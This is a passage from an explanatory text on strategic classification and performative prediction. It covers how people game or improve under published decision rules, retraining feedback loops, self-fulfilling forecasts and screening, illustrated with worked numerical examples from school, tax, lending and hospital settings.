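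The researchers used these measurements to build a "strategy-robust" rule, meant to be as accurate as possible after people had responded to it. They compared it with a standard rule, fitted to behaviour recorded before anyone had a reason to change it. The standard rule for income added 0.63 cents to a person's pay for each call she made and deducted 0.40 cents for each text she sent. The robust rule changed the payment for calls only slightly, to 0.54 cents, but cut the deduction for a daytime text to 0.11 cents. Frankel and Kartik recommend this kind of flattening, and the robust rule applied it most heavily to the evidence that is easiest to fake.

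In the final weeks, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two rules and either kept the formula secret or disclosed it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, report the typical gap between what each person received and what she should have received, averaged over income and several other targets:

| | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
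| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, while replacing it with a disclosed robust rule raised the error by only 9.3%. When both formulas were public, the robust rule's advantage was statistically significant for all targets combined (*p* = 0.021), but not for income alone (*p* = 0.495). If nobody had responded to the incentives, the standard rule would have been slightly more accurate.

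These errors are large given that payments averaged less than $4. Phone use predicted income and intelligence poorly even before anyone had a reason to fake it, and a lender with better data might see a different effect.

When the formula was secret, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against the direction that the rule rewarded. People who were trying to look rich seem to have made fewer calls and sent more texts, although the estimates for that challenge were too noisy to be sure. When the researchers disclosed the formula, about 75% of the changes went in the rewarded direction, but only 17% were both in that direction and statistically significant. Podimata observes that people seldom know a rule in full. Participants who saw the formula also had a calculator for their earnings, so they came closer to full knowledge than most applicants ever will, but their responses were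 still imprecise.

The experiment supports the claim that a judge who plans for faking can both make more accurate decisions and reward faking less. A participant who held back 100 daytime texts gained about 40 cents under the standard rule and 11 cents under the robust one. Even under the robust rule, she did better than an equally well-paid neighbour who used her phone as usual.

The experiment could not have produced the school's sudden jump to a stricter cutoff, because pay changed smoothly with behaviour instead of depending on a pass mark. It also could not test a negative threshold or a two-cut rule, because the researchers used only formulas that added or subtracted a fixed amount for each action. No participant could become a high earner by making more calls, so the experiment measured how people imitate a quality, not whether a rule leads them to acquire it.

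## Whether a rule buys improvement or imitation

The phone users in Nairobi could only imitate high earners. When people can also improve the quality being judged, whether they improve or imitate depends partly on which features the rule rewards. A judge who only wants to predict the quality can use any feature that tends to accompany it, but one who wants people to improve has to get them to change something that causes it.

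Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, describe a case where rewarding imitation instead of improvement could do harm. Some child-welfare agencies score families for risk, partly on their past use of aid such as food stamps and public housing. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argues that this may lead families to avoid aid for fear of a high score. Even if past use of aid does predict risk, avoiding aid would lower a family's score without making its children safer.

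### A correlate that predicts better than a cause

Suppose a school predicts applicants' later grades from how much they have studied and how many books their parents own. Grades really depend on study and on how much adults read to the child years ago:

grade = study + 2 × early reading.

Study and early reading are unrelated, and each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The school cannot observe early reading, but the number of books matches it exactly until families respond to the rule. Books account for 80% of the variation in grades and study for 20%. The most accurate rule gives study a weight of 1 and books a weight of 2, and makes no errors.

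The school now publishes its rule, and a random half of families respond. Each has a budget that buys either 2 units of books or half a unit of study. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) proves that if each feature has a fixed cost per unit, people who respond to a linear rule change only the feature with the highest weight per unit of cost. Spending the budget on books raises a child's predicted grade by 4 points, while spending it on study raises it by half a point. Every responding family therefore buys books, and nobody's grades improve. The school's predictions are now 4 points too high for half the applicants. If it subtracts the average rise of 2 points from every prediction, each one is still wrong by 2 points.

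| Weights on study and books | What responding families buy | Average squared error | Rise in average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Books | 4.0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | Books | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0.2 | Study | 3.2 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 0 | Study | 4.0 | 0.25 |

Predicting the average grade for everyone would give an error of about 5. The second row is the most accurate linear rule once the school accounts for how people respond to it, and it still leads nobody to study. The school has to accept a larger error to get any improvement, but it doesn't have to ignore books entirely. Giving books a weight of 0.2 uses some of their predictive value while keeping study the more worthwhile choice.

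When families invest in study, grades change as well as the features. In *Causal Strategic Classification*, Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) design a learning method that accounts for both changes. They divide the variables into causal (such as study), correlative (such as books) and unobserved.

### When some rule can make studying pay

The school could lower the weight on books, but a teacher has a harder problem if cheating and studying both raise the same marks. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a student divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. Each action raises one or more features, possibly with diminishing returns. The teacher sees only the features and announces how they combine into a grade. Raising a feature never lowers the grade.

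In their classroom example, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the test and 2 to the homework. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Studying raises either mark more slowly, but the teacher can still make it the best way to raise the overall grade. Suppose returns are constant. If the test counts for the whole grade, an hour of cheating adds 3 points and an hour of studying adds 2. If each mark counts for half, an hour of studying still adds 2 points to the grade, but an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Studying is the best choice whenever the test's weight is between one third and two thirds.

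If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each mark, no grading scheme would get the student to study, because 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying would earn the same two marks and leave 20 minutes to raise them further.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle. If less effort on other actions can match the desired action on every feature, no rule of this type will elicit the desired action. Otherwise, some linear rule will, so more complicated rules achieve nothing that linear rules cannot. The proof uses linear programming duality. When no mixture of actions can match the desired one with less effort, each feature can be assigned a value that makes the desired action the best use of effort. The teacher can then use those values as weights, after adjusting them for diminishing returns.

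That conclusion assumes all students have the same abilities. Suppose one student gains 5 points an hour by cheating on tests and another gains 5 points an hour by copying homework, with everything else as before. The first will study only if the test counts for between 33% and 40% of the grade, and the second only if it counts for between 60% and 67%. No single set of weights works for both, but a nonlinear rule that sets the grade to the lower of the two marks makes studying the best choice for both students.

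Kleinberg and Raghavan leave mixed groups and accept-or-reject rules for later work. They assume that the teacher knows how every action affects every feature. In *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025) study accept-or-reject rules when some features cause others. They describe which linear rules lead fully informed people to make the desired effort, and show that finding such a rule can be computationally hard.

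### Why the judge needs to know causes

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the improvement a rule produces as the average change in the true outcome that people's responses to it cause. They say that a rule incentivizes improvement if this number is positive and gaming otherwise. (Taken literally, a rule that everyone ignores incentivizes gaming.)

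Their main example is a software company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, or better engineers may contribute more. The company would see the same correlation either way, but extra contributing would raise applicants' skill only in the first case.

Miller and colleagues show that a judge need not reward only causes. Rewarding an effect can also produce improvement if the easiest way to change the effect is to change its cause. Exams depend on this. A high mark is an effect of knowledge, and learning the material is often the easiest way to get one.

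Their central theorem shows that designing a rule for improvement is at least as hard as finding out what causes what. The argument supposes a procedure that, given data and people's costs, always finds a rule that produces improvement if one exists and otherwise reports failure. If two variables, such as contributions and skill, have a direct causal link of unknown direction, the procedure can be run with skill as the outcome and contributions as the only thing people can change. It will find a rule if contributions cause skill and report failure if skill causes contributions. Repeating this for every linked pair would reveal the direction of every link, which observational data generally cannot do. The proof assumes that each cause can be changed in a way that raises its effect on average.

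Miller and colleagues say that these are "not hardness results per se", since a judge may have other ways to learn about causes. In *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020), Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod point out that publishing a rule is an experiment. Their judge first records average outcomes under a rule that rewards nothing, then rewards each visible feature in turn, on separate groups if necessary. The school would find that rewarding books doesn't change grades and that rewarding study raises them. In their linear model, these averages are enough to calculate the rule that improves outcomes most, even if the judge doesn't know which hidden features are involved. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021) also uses people's strategic responses to recover causal relationships.

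Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that predictions are much less accurate while such experiments run, and that the method suits outcomes that appear quickly. A lender can soon see who misses a payment, but a school might wait years for each round of results.

### Prediction, better outcomes and true effects

Shavit and colleagues separate three aims that a judge might have: predicting outcomes accurately, improving them, and estimating the true causal effect of each feature. In their car-insurance example, the insurer sees whether a customer owns a car, drives a minivan or has a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively she drives. Each aim favours a different feature:

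- Driving a minivan helps prediction because many minivan drivers are careful parents, but buying one makes nobody more careful.
- Rewarding car ownership improves outcomes because people drive a new car more carefully to protect it. Ownership itself prevents no accidents, and the reward also goes to people who already had a car and drive no better than before.
- A motorcycle licence has a real causal benefit, since riders learn how motorcyclists behave on the road. But learning to ride also makes people more reckless, and on balance rewarding the licence causes more accidents.

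The licence shows that even rewarding a true cause can backfire, if the action that changes it has side effects.

Improvement and prediction conflict because a rule's error has two parts, if people's responses are unrelated to their original features. The first is the error the rule would have made if nobody had responded, and the second is its error in predicting how much the responses change the outcome. For the school's original weights of 1 and 2, the first part is 0 and the second is 4. For weights of 1 and 1, both parts are 1. For a rule that ignores books, the first part is 4 and the second is 0.

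Shavit and colleagues state that the true causal weights serve all three aims when the judge can see every feature that affects the outcome. Those weights do serve prediction and estimation perfectly, but by the paper's formula, the best weights for improvement also depend on how easily people can change each feature. Suppose two features have equal effects, but a unit of effort moves one of them twice as far. If the overall size of the weights is fixed, as it is in the paper, the best weights for improvement are in the ratio 4 to 1, and the true weights of 1 to 1 achieve about 86% of the possible gain. The three aims are therefore close when nothing is hidden, but they require exactly the same weights only in special cases.

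### Cutoffs when people really improve

*PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) assumes that every response to a cutoff is genuine and that each person can improve by a limited amount. If everyone applying to the school that wanted a quality of at least 0.5 could add up to 0.2 by studying instead of faking, any cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 would produce no mistakes, whereas only 0.7 was perfect when all the applicants could fake. Everyone who reached the cutoff would be truly qualified, and everyone who was qualified at the start could reach it.

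This makes learning easier, because the school only has to find a cutoff that is slightly too strict. Attias and colleagues recommend setting it at the lowest score of any qualified applicant in the data. With enough examples, this cutoff is likely to produce no mistakes, which ordinary learning from a sample cannot achieve.

But accuracy no longer helps the school choose among these cutoffs. At a cutoff of 0.5, a fifth of all applicants go from unqualified to qualified. At 0.6 a tenth do, and at 0.7 none do, because only people who were already qualified can reach the cutoff. In each case, a fifth of applicants raise their quality, by 0.1 on average. Attias and colleagues deliberately do not count it as an error when a qualified person has to work to get in or when an unqualified person cannot reach a cutoff that is too strict.

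Learning can also be harder when people really change than when they only game the rule. If a rule wrongly accepts some kind of person, others may turn themselves into that kind. Attias and colleagues give the example of a good marathon runner judged by a rule that wrongly uses strength as a measure of endurance. She builds up her strength and loses her endurance, whereas if she had only faked the strength, she could still run a marathon.

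Shrivastava and colleagues allow several features and treat improvement as a matter of chance. They assume that anyone who acquires a set of features becomes as likely to succeed as people who already had them. With a single score, the most accurate cutoff then lies between the best one for people who do not respond and the best one for people who only game. They also prove that the best rule against pure gaming is at least as accurate as the best rule for people who do not respond, even if people actually improve. A judge who cannot tell whether people will improve or game can therefore choose the stricter rule, the one against gaming, without losing accuracy relative to the other.

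The assumption behind these results fails in the school example, because it implies that a child whose parents buy a shelf of books becomes as good a student as one who grew up with them. The same assumption affects the paper's experiments. On US survey data about income, 2,310 of the 2,640 people who responded to the paper's rule improved, but Shrivastava and colleagues drew those outcomes from a model fitted to the original data and did not observe real people responding.

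### Firms that anticipate gaming

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can choose to cheat or improve. Cheating is easier, but improving tends to raise the score more and always makes an unqualified person qualified. The size of either boost is uncertain. People just below the cutoff tend to cheat, since a small boost is probably enough.

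Under some conditions on the scores and boosts, a firm that anticipates how people will respond to its cutoff sets a higher one than a firm that doesn't. Fewer unqualified people can reach the higher cutoff by cheating, and if improving is easy enough, more of them improve instead. More qualified people cheat, because more of them now fall just short, but the firm gains from accepting them however they get in. If improving is too hard, nobody improves, and the higher cutoff only shifts cheating from unqualified people to qualified ones.

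Fairness constraints can undo some of the benefit. To equalize acceptance rates or true positive rates, a firm typically lowers the cutoff for the disadvantaged group and raises it for the other. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh show that this can reduce improvement in the disadvantaged group and lead more of its unqualified members to cheat. In their simulations based on US credit scores, either constraint reduced improvement among African American borrowers when the firm ignored people's responses. The reduction was much smaller when the firm anticipated those responses, because it expected some borrowers to improve and so had to lower the cutoff only a little to equalize acceptance rates.

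In simulated groups where few people were qualified at the start, however, the firm that anticipated responses chose a lower cutoff than the firm that did not. The simulations may also overstate how much improvement raises scores. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite estimates that genuine steps such as paying on time add 45 to 85 points to a credit score, but they appear to model these steps as adding 45% to 85% of the whole score range. On the usual scale of 300 to 850, those gains are only about 8% to 15% of the range.

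### Promotion and relegation

In a single test with one score, a student has no reason to learn if cheating takes less effort. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) shows that a series of tests can change this, because learning lasts and cheating has to be repeated. Suppose a unit of learning takes 1 unit of effort, the student keeps 80% of it until the next test, and she values effort saved next time at 80% of effort saved today. Learning now saves her 0.8 units of effort next time, which is worth 0.64 to her today, so the net effort of learning is 0.36. If cheating takes less effort than that, she will never learn, whatever cutoffs the school sets. If it takes more, a suitable design may make learning worthwhile.

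The design is a ladder of levels, where a high score promotes the student, a low one relegates her, and anything in between leaves her where she is. Higher levels bring larger rewards and a "leg-up", a boost to her real ability from better teaching or resources. Without the leg-up, forgetting eventually outweighs the rewards, which limits how high any student can climb. With it, students can reach any level honestly if the rewards and the cost of cheating are both high enough. In the example, a cheating cost of 0.48 or more would be enough.

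Huang and colleagues set each cutoff at the ability level where the leg-up exactly offsets forgetting. If the cutoffs were closer together, a student could cheat her way to a promotion and then gain the ability she lacked from the leg-up.

The model has a single kind of ability, and the designer must know how patient and forgetful people are. In one simulation, a designer who overestimated retention by 10% set cutoffs so ambitious that students ended up only cheating, which reduced the design's value by 82%. Underestimating retention by 10% reduced the value by less than 1%.

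### When a costly signal is worth rewarding

It may make sense to reward a feature even if acquiring it improves nothing. The economist Michael Spence argued in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that if a qualification is easier for able workers to earn than for others, employers can use it to tell them apart, even if the course teaches nothing.

The argument is sound for a judge who wants accurate verdicts. The cutoff of 0.7 worked this way for the school whose applicants could all fake. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that when responses never change outcomes, raising a linear rule's cutoff in the same way makes the rule exactly as accurate as it would be if nobody responded.

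Books do not work as a signal for the school because they cost every family the same, however much anyone read to the child. A full shelf is therefore partly evidence of which families responded to the rule. Even a signal that works is a waste if sorting people only divides up a fixed reward. The sorting has to prevent something costly, such as a loan to someone who will default.

It can be hard to tell whether an action is a signal or an improvement. Shavit and colleagues note that insurers often charge less to drivers who have taken a driving course. The course might teach people to drive safely, or it might only attract people who already do. Suppose it costs a careful driver $100 in money and trouble and a reckless one $500. If the course teaches nothing, a $300 discount still identifies the careful drivers, because only they take it, but at $600 everyone takes it and the insurer can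 no longer tell the two groups apart. If the course does teach safe driving, the $300 discount goes only to people who did not need the lessons, while the $600 discount makes the reckless drivers safer.

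## Retraining, timing and commitment

Shavit and colleagues' judge learns how people respond by deliberately trying several rules and comparing the results. Many institutions use a simpler method, which computer scientists call retraining. They collect the latest data, adopt the rule that would have made the fewest mistakes on it, and repeat this when new data arrive. Retraining works well when the world changes for reasons unrelated to the rule. But a judge who retrains takes each change in behaviour as given, even if the last rule caused it.

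### Best for its own data, or best of all

R(*a*, *b*) is the share of wrong verdicts when a judge applies rule *a* to people who have responded to rule *b*. People normally respond to the rule the judge uses, so the error that matters in practice is R(*a*, *a*).

- Rule *a* is performatively stable if R(*a*, *a*) ≤ R(*b*, *a*) for every other rule *b*.
- Rule *a* is performatively optimal if R(*a*, *a*) ≤ R(*b*, *b*) for every other rule *b*.

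A judge can check stability with one set of data by retraining and seeing whether the same rule comes back. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that optimality is much harder to certify because the judge has to know how people would respond to every other rule. Neither property implies the other, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) warns that a stable rule can be far from optimal.

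In the running example, the tax office has only one stable rule, a cutoff of about −0.63. With that cutoff, 76% of taxpayers comply and 78% of verdicts are right. The best ordinary cutoff, −0.26, gets 85% right, and the reversed rule, which accepts only very low scores, gets 87%.

The stable cutoff is too lenient. If the office raises it by 0.1, accuracy on a fixed pile of returns hardly changes, because the old cutoff was already the best for that pile. But the incentive gap widens and compliance rises to 81%. At a lenient cutoff, the office judges honest people far more accurately than dishonest ones, so accuracy rises to 82% as more people comply. A judge who retrains never discovers this gain, because she compares rules only on returns that people have already filed. Frankel and Kartik's judge had the opposite problem, because her stable rule relied too heavily on a score that people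 could inflate.

### A tax office that retrains every year

Penn and Patty's tax office works out everyone's response in advance. Suppose it retrains once a year instead, and taxpayers respond fully to each new rule. If a share π of last year's taxpayers complied, the most accurate cutoff for last year's returns is

0.5 + ln((1 − π)/π).

The office begins with the 16% who would comply unprompted, and three years later it is back where it started:

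| Compliance last year | New cutoff | Accuracy on last year's returns | Compliance this year | Accuracy this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 2.2 | 85% | 44% | 60% |
| 44% | 0.7 | 70% | 98% | 61% |
| 98% | −3.2 | 98% | 16% | 16% |

The collapse comes in the third year, when the office fits its rule to returns that are nearly all honest and so leaves nearly everyone alone. The rule that scores best on past data, at 98%, does worst in use. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) uses the same step in a proof. If everybody is qualified, the institution's best response is to accept everybody, which makes TPR minus FPR zero.

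Over the whole cycle, the office gets 46% of its verdicts right. A fixed cutoff of about 0.4 would have got 69% right on the same returns. If the office had used that cutoff throughout, taxpayers would have responded to it, and 72% of verdicts would have been right.

Plain retraining reaches the stable rule only if the office happens to start there. A rule is called stable if retraining under it produces the same rule again, but nearby rules don't necessarily move towards it. A small departure from 76% compliance roughly triples each year and changes direction. If the office starts from 77%, compliance goes to 71%, 86%, 37%, 95% and 17%, and then joins the cycle.

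The office could damp these swings by updating its estimate of the compliance rate more slowly. If it moves the estimate only a quarter of the way towards each new figure, the cutoff settles at its stable value after about seven years. Accuracy is still seven points below what the best ordinary cutoff would achieve.

Better evidence alone doesn't stop the cycle either. If compliers' scores centre on 4 instead of 1, compliance alternates between 16% and almost 100%. But if 5% of people never comply whatever the rule, the office never relaxes completely, everyone else keeps complying, and the loop settles at 95% compliance and 99% accuracy. Liu and colleagues' theorem about nearly perfect evidence has a similar condition, which is that some people must find qualifying not worthwhile even under a perfect rule.

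### When retraining settles down

The first results on performative prediction avoided such cycles by assuming that a model has only a weak influence on its data. Farina and Perdomo (2026) explain in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that retraining two different models must produce models that are closer together. Each round then brings the model closer to the stable one. The tax office's yearly retraining would behave this way if the stakes were lower. If being left alone were worth 1 instead of 4, compliance would settle at 37%.

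Farina and Perdomo call these limits on influence "patently false in practice", and two lines of research in 2026 try to avoid assuming them. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) assumes that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. Hardt's example is a video platform. People watch good videos for longer, but they also watch whatever the platform predicts they will watch, because it displays those videos more prominently.

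Suppose a video's quality is worth one minute of viewing, and each predicted minute adds two more minutes of viewing. Starting from a prediction of zero, retraining gives predictions of 1, 3, 7 and 15 minutes, and they keep growing. Hardt adds regularization, a penalty on large predictions that modellers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. With a suitable penalty, each new prediction is a third of the observed viewing time, and the predictions settle at one minute. A large enough penalty makes the loop converge, however strong the feedback is.

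The platform's predictions then rank videos by quality, but they are inaccurate: it predicts one minute for the video of quality 1, and people watch for three. The ranking is reliable only if feedback is equally strong for every video. With the same penalty, the prediction for a video of quality 2 that gets no boost from its prediction would settle at 0.67 minutes, below the one minute predicted for the boosted video of quality 1. Hardt's formulas cover unequal feedback, and he notes that the stable predictions then need not follow quality. His theory also requires the best new prediction to be a straight-line function of the last one, which isn't true in the tax office example.

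Sometimes no stable model exists, because any prediction becomes wrong once people act on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospitals that predict which patients will soon return and offer preventive care to those at high risk. Suppose one type of patient returns 60% of the time without this care and 20% of the time with it, and the hospital offers it when the predicted risk is above 50%. A prediction of 60% triggers the care, so only 20% return. The hospital retrains, predicts 20% and withdraws the care, so 60% return and the next retrained model predicts 60% again.

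Farina and Perdomo propose choosing at random among several models. A mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on all the resulting cases taken together. They prove that if the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has no separate valleys, there are mixtures as close to stable as one likes, however strongly the models affect the data. Their method finds one after trying only a small number of models, which grows in proportion to the number of adjustable parameters and very slowly with the precision required. Finding a single stable model can be much harder. They cite a proof that this problem is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game.

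For the hospital, such a mixture would predict a risk just above 50% for a random quarter of these patients and just below 50% for the rest. On average, half of all these patients would return, as predicted. But three quarters would get no preventive care, even though giving it to everyone would cut returns to 20%. Stability ensures that the predictions fit the cases they produce, but not that those cases are the ones the hospital should want.

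### Low expectations that prove correct

A feedback loop can also settle into more than one equilibrium. Liu and colleagues build on a 1993 model by the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury, in which workers decide whether to invest in a qualification and employers see only a noisy signal of it.

Suppose 90% of trained applicants pass an employer's test, and so do 20% of untrained ones. Nobody would train for its own sake, but 60% of people would train if it raised their chance of a job by 70 percentage points. An employer who expects 60% of applicants to be trained hires those who pass, since 87% of them would be trained. Training then raises a person's chance of a job from 20% to 90%, so 60% do train. Another employer expects only 10% of applicants to be trained. Only one in three of those who pass would be trained, so she hires nobody. Training then can't improve anyone's chance of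 a job, so nobody trains, and the trained share is even lower than the 10% she expected.

Both rules are stable, but the second employer judges every applicant correctly, while the first is right about only 86% of them. An employer who could announce her rule in advance and cared only about accuracy would therefore choose the second rule, even though it punishes compliance and rewards gaming.

Liu and colleagues' institution would not choose to hire nobody, because its aim is different. It gains from each qualified person it accepts, loses from each unqualified one, and gets nothing from a correct rejection. When the gain and the loss are equal, this aim is the same as Penn and Patty's precision aim with a standard of one half. The institution gains nothing by hiring nobody, so it would do better to promise to hire everyone who passes and keep that promise long enough for people to train.

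Coate and Loury applied this reasoning to discrimination. An employer may hold opposite expectations about two groups that start out identical, and both can prove correct. According to Liu and colleagues, Coate and Loury found that requiring equal hiring rates might still leave one group investing too little. In the example, ignoring group membership would be enough to get both groups to train. If half the applicants come from a group where 60% train and half from a group where nobody does, 30% of the pool is trained. At that rate it is worth hiring everyone who passes, and then 60% of each group will train.

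A common rule works less well when the groups' evidence differs. In one of Liu and colleagues' models, each group has a different perfect criterion. Suppose the criterion that suits one group gives the other only half as large an incentive gap, the costs of qualifying are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a job is worth 0.8. Then 80% of the favoured group and 40% of the other become qualified. Which group is favoured depends on which was slightly ahead at first. If the institution minds bad hires more than missed good ones, it instead never settles on one criterion and keeps switching to the one that suits whichever group is behind.

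Separate rules fix this problem, and both groups reach 80%. But when no criterion is perfect, a separate rule can keep a group in a trap that it would have escaped under a common rule. In simulations based on US credit scores, Liu and colleagues found that the effect of separate rules could depend on how many people in each group were qualified at the start.

They also simulated subsidies that lowered the cost to Black borrowers of becoming creditworthy. The subsidies generally raised the share who became creditworthy, until the average cost fell below 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Below that point, under separate rules, larger subsidies lowered the long-run share, and at an average cost of 0.30 the loop had entered a cycle. The simulations used real score distributions but invented costs and responses, so they show how such loops can behave without showing that any lender's loop has behaved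 this way.

### Who leads when both sides keep adjusting

The tax office and its taxpayers have so far adjusted at the same speed. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that when the speeds are very different, the slower side effectively moves first. Suppose an email company retrains its spam filter every few hours, and spammers revise their messages once a week. A spammer who plans ahead will ignore today's filter, which will soon be replaced, and choose the message that does best against the filter the company trains in response. If the company kept each filter for months, spammers would fit their messages to the current one.

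Zrnic and colleagues mention ride-sharing drivers who used a fast algorithm in this way. The drivers went offline together, waited for the platform to raise prices in response to the apparent shortage, and then came back.

Zrnic and colleagues give examples in which both sides do better when the people being judged move first. Suppose a judge predicts an outcome from one feature whose true weight is 1, and everyone can raise that feature by up to 2 units without changing the outcome. If the judge moves first, people will raise the feature by the full 2 units whatever positive weight she chooses, so she sets the weight at only 0.2. People gain 0.4, and gaming adds 0.8 to her average squared error. If the people move first, they do best to raise the feature by 1 unit, because raising it further would make the judge lower the weight so much that they would gain less. She sets the weight at 0.5,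 people gain 0.5, and gaming adds 0.5 to her average squared error.

This example works only if the judge can't subtract the rise, even though it is the same for everyone. If she could, she would make no extra error in either order. Zrnic and colleagues' second example doesn't have this weakness, because only the people who deserve rejection change their features. They prove that in that example neither side is ever worse off when the people being judged lead than when the judge does. In simulations, both sides did strictly better with the judged people leading if people could change their features a lot and few enough of them deserved acceptance. Otherwise the order made no difference.

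The people being judged also have to act together. In the first example, someone acting alone has no effect on the judge's weight, so that person uses the full 2 units. If everyone does the same, the result is no better than when the judge leads.

The tax example shows how much coordination could help. If taxpayers could collectively commit to 90% compliance, and the tax office then fitted its rule to their returns, it would accept every score above −1.7. It would get 90% of verdicts right, more than under any rule it could announce, and would audit fewer than 1% of honest people. But at that cutoff, complying raises a taxpayer's chance of avoiding an audit by only four percentage points, so only a quarter of taxpayers would comply if each decided individually.

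Millions of taxpayers can't make such a promise, so only the office can lead. It can do so by keeping each rule long enough that people respond to it rather than to their guess about the next one. Changing rules slowly partly substitutes for commitment, but the office is still tempted to relax the rule once most people comply.

### Making people easier to predict

Retraining will never produce the reversed rule, which rewards low scores, because the most accurate rule on any fixed set of returns accepts high scores. The reversed rule can therefore be optimal but never stable. To find it, a judge has to compare how accurate rules are after people have responded to them. Zrnic and colleagues' slow judge does this by changing her rule slightly at random, waiting for the response, measuring her error, and moving in whichever direction reduced it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning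 to predict people from steering them, but she cannot tell from her measurements which of the two reduced her error.

The difference is easier to see with forecasts than with verdicts. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a bank that charges more interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose a borrower's chance of default is 30% if the bank forecasts 0% and rises steadily to 80% if the bank forecasts 100%. The only accurate forecast is 60%, because it leads to a default rate of 60%.

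A common way to grade forecasts is by their squared error. If a forecast can't affect the outcome, this makes honesty the best policy, since a forecaster expects the lowest penalty when she reports the probability she believes. Once the outcome depends on the forecast, honesty can lose. If the forecast is *p* and the resulting chance of default is *q*, the expected penalty is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q* × (1 − *q*).

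The first part measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the borrower is, which a forecaster normally can't change. With the honest forecast, the first part is zero and the second is 0.24. If the bank forecasts certain default instead, *q* becomes 80%, so the first part is 0.04 and the second is 0.16, for a total of 0.20. The bank gets a better grade for a less honest forecast, and a fifth of its borrowers default when they would otherwise have repaid.

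Steering can also help people. If the default rate rose steadily from 20% to 70% as the forecast rose from zero to 100%, the honest forecast would be 40%. The forecast with the best grade would be zero, which would cut the default rate to 20%. As with the tax office, the grade improves whenever people behave more alike.

Starting from zero, a bank that only retrains would forecast 30%, 45%, 52.5% and so on, approaching the honest forecast of 60%. Hardt shows that a modeller can use the first two steps of such a sequence to calculate how strong the feedback is and go straight to the final forecast. The bank could use the same calculation to work out how to steer outcomes with its forecasts.

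Anyone who compares the bank's forecasts with the results can detect this kind of steering, because the bank forecasts 100% and sees 80%. Some harmful predictions produce no such mismatch. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that predict whether a patient will die, which may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. Suppose such a model predicts death for 100 patients, 40 of whom would have survived with treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from all 100 and they all die, the predictions are 100% accurate, whereas they would have been 60% accurate if treatment had continued. Retraining on these results confirms the model's predictions, because every patient predicted to die did die.

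The hospital with the preventive care has the reverse problem. When it flags 100 patients as likely to return, its care reduces the number who do from 60 to 20, so the flags look mostly wrong. Kim and Perdomo's school likewise hopes that its predictions of who will drop out turn out to be wrong. A reviewer who picked the model that was more accurate in use would keep the one that caused 40 deaths over the one that prevented 40 returns to hospital. To tell them apart, she would need to know what happens to similar patients when nobody acts on a prediction.

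### How much power steering takes

Few judges can change people's behaviour as much as this bank can. Fybish and Susnjak describe performative power, which Hardt and other researchers introduced as a measure of how much a firm can influence people's behaviour. A firm with a lot of it can use its predictions to steer people towards behaviour that is more profitable for the firm.

If borrowers can easily get a loan elsewhere, one bank's forecast affects them much less. Suppose the forecast can move the default rate only between 57% and 62%. The honest forecast is still 60%, but the best-graded one is now 60.6%, and it improves the grade too little to notice. Competition therefore protects people from a bank that steers outcomes to make its forecasts more accurate, unless all the banks rely on the same credit score. The company that supplies the score would then have influence that no single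 bank has.

The tax office has no competitors, and its power depends on the stakes, meaning how much being left alone is worth to taxpayers. If the stakes were below about 1.7 instead of 4, too few people would respond for the office to gain accuracy by rewarding low scores. But lower stakes also weaken every rule that encourages compliance. At stakes of 1.7, even the cutoff with the largest incentive gap would get only 62% of taxpayers to comply, compared with 98% at 4.

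## Screening when honest performance can be costly

A judge can also screen people, which means setting terms under which their choices reveal what they know. The insurer's $300 discount did this, because only careful drivers found the driving course worth taking. A rule is incentive-compatible if each person does best under it by reporting or performing honestly, so that the judge can take the evidence at face value. The rule that best fits honest evidence is often not incentive-compatible, and people who could show a good result may then do better by hiding it.

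### Evidence that people can withhold but not forge

*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) studies situations where what people can report depends on the truth, which economists call partial verification. In its simplest form, people can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. A customer with $10,000 in savings can prove it with a bank statement or make the balance look smaller, but a customer with $2,000 cannot prove they have $10,000.

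Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, use savings to show that the effect depends on what the judge is looking for. A lender that wants collateral can rely on the savings customers show, because they gain by showing everything they have. A charity that wants to help only people with low savings learns nothing from what applicants show, because anyone can look poor by hiding savings.

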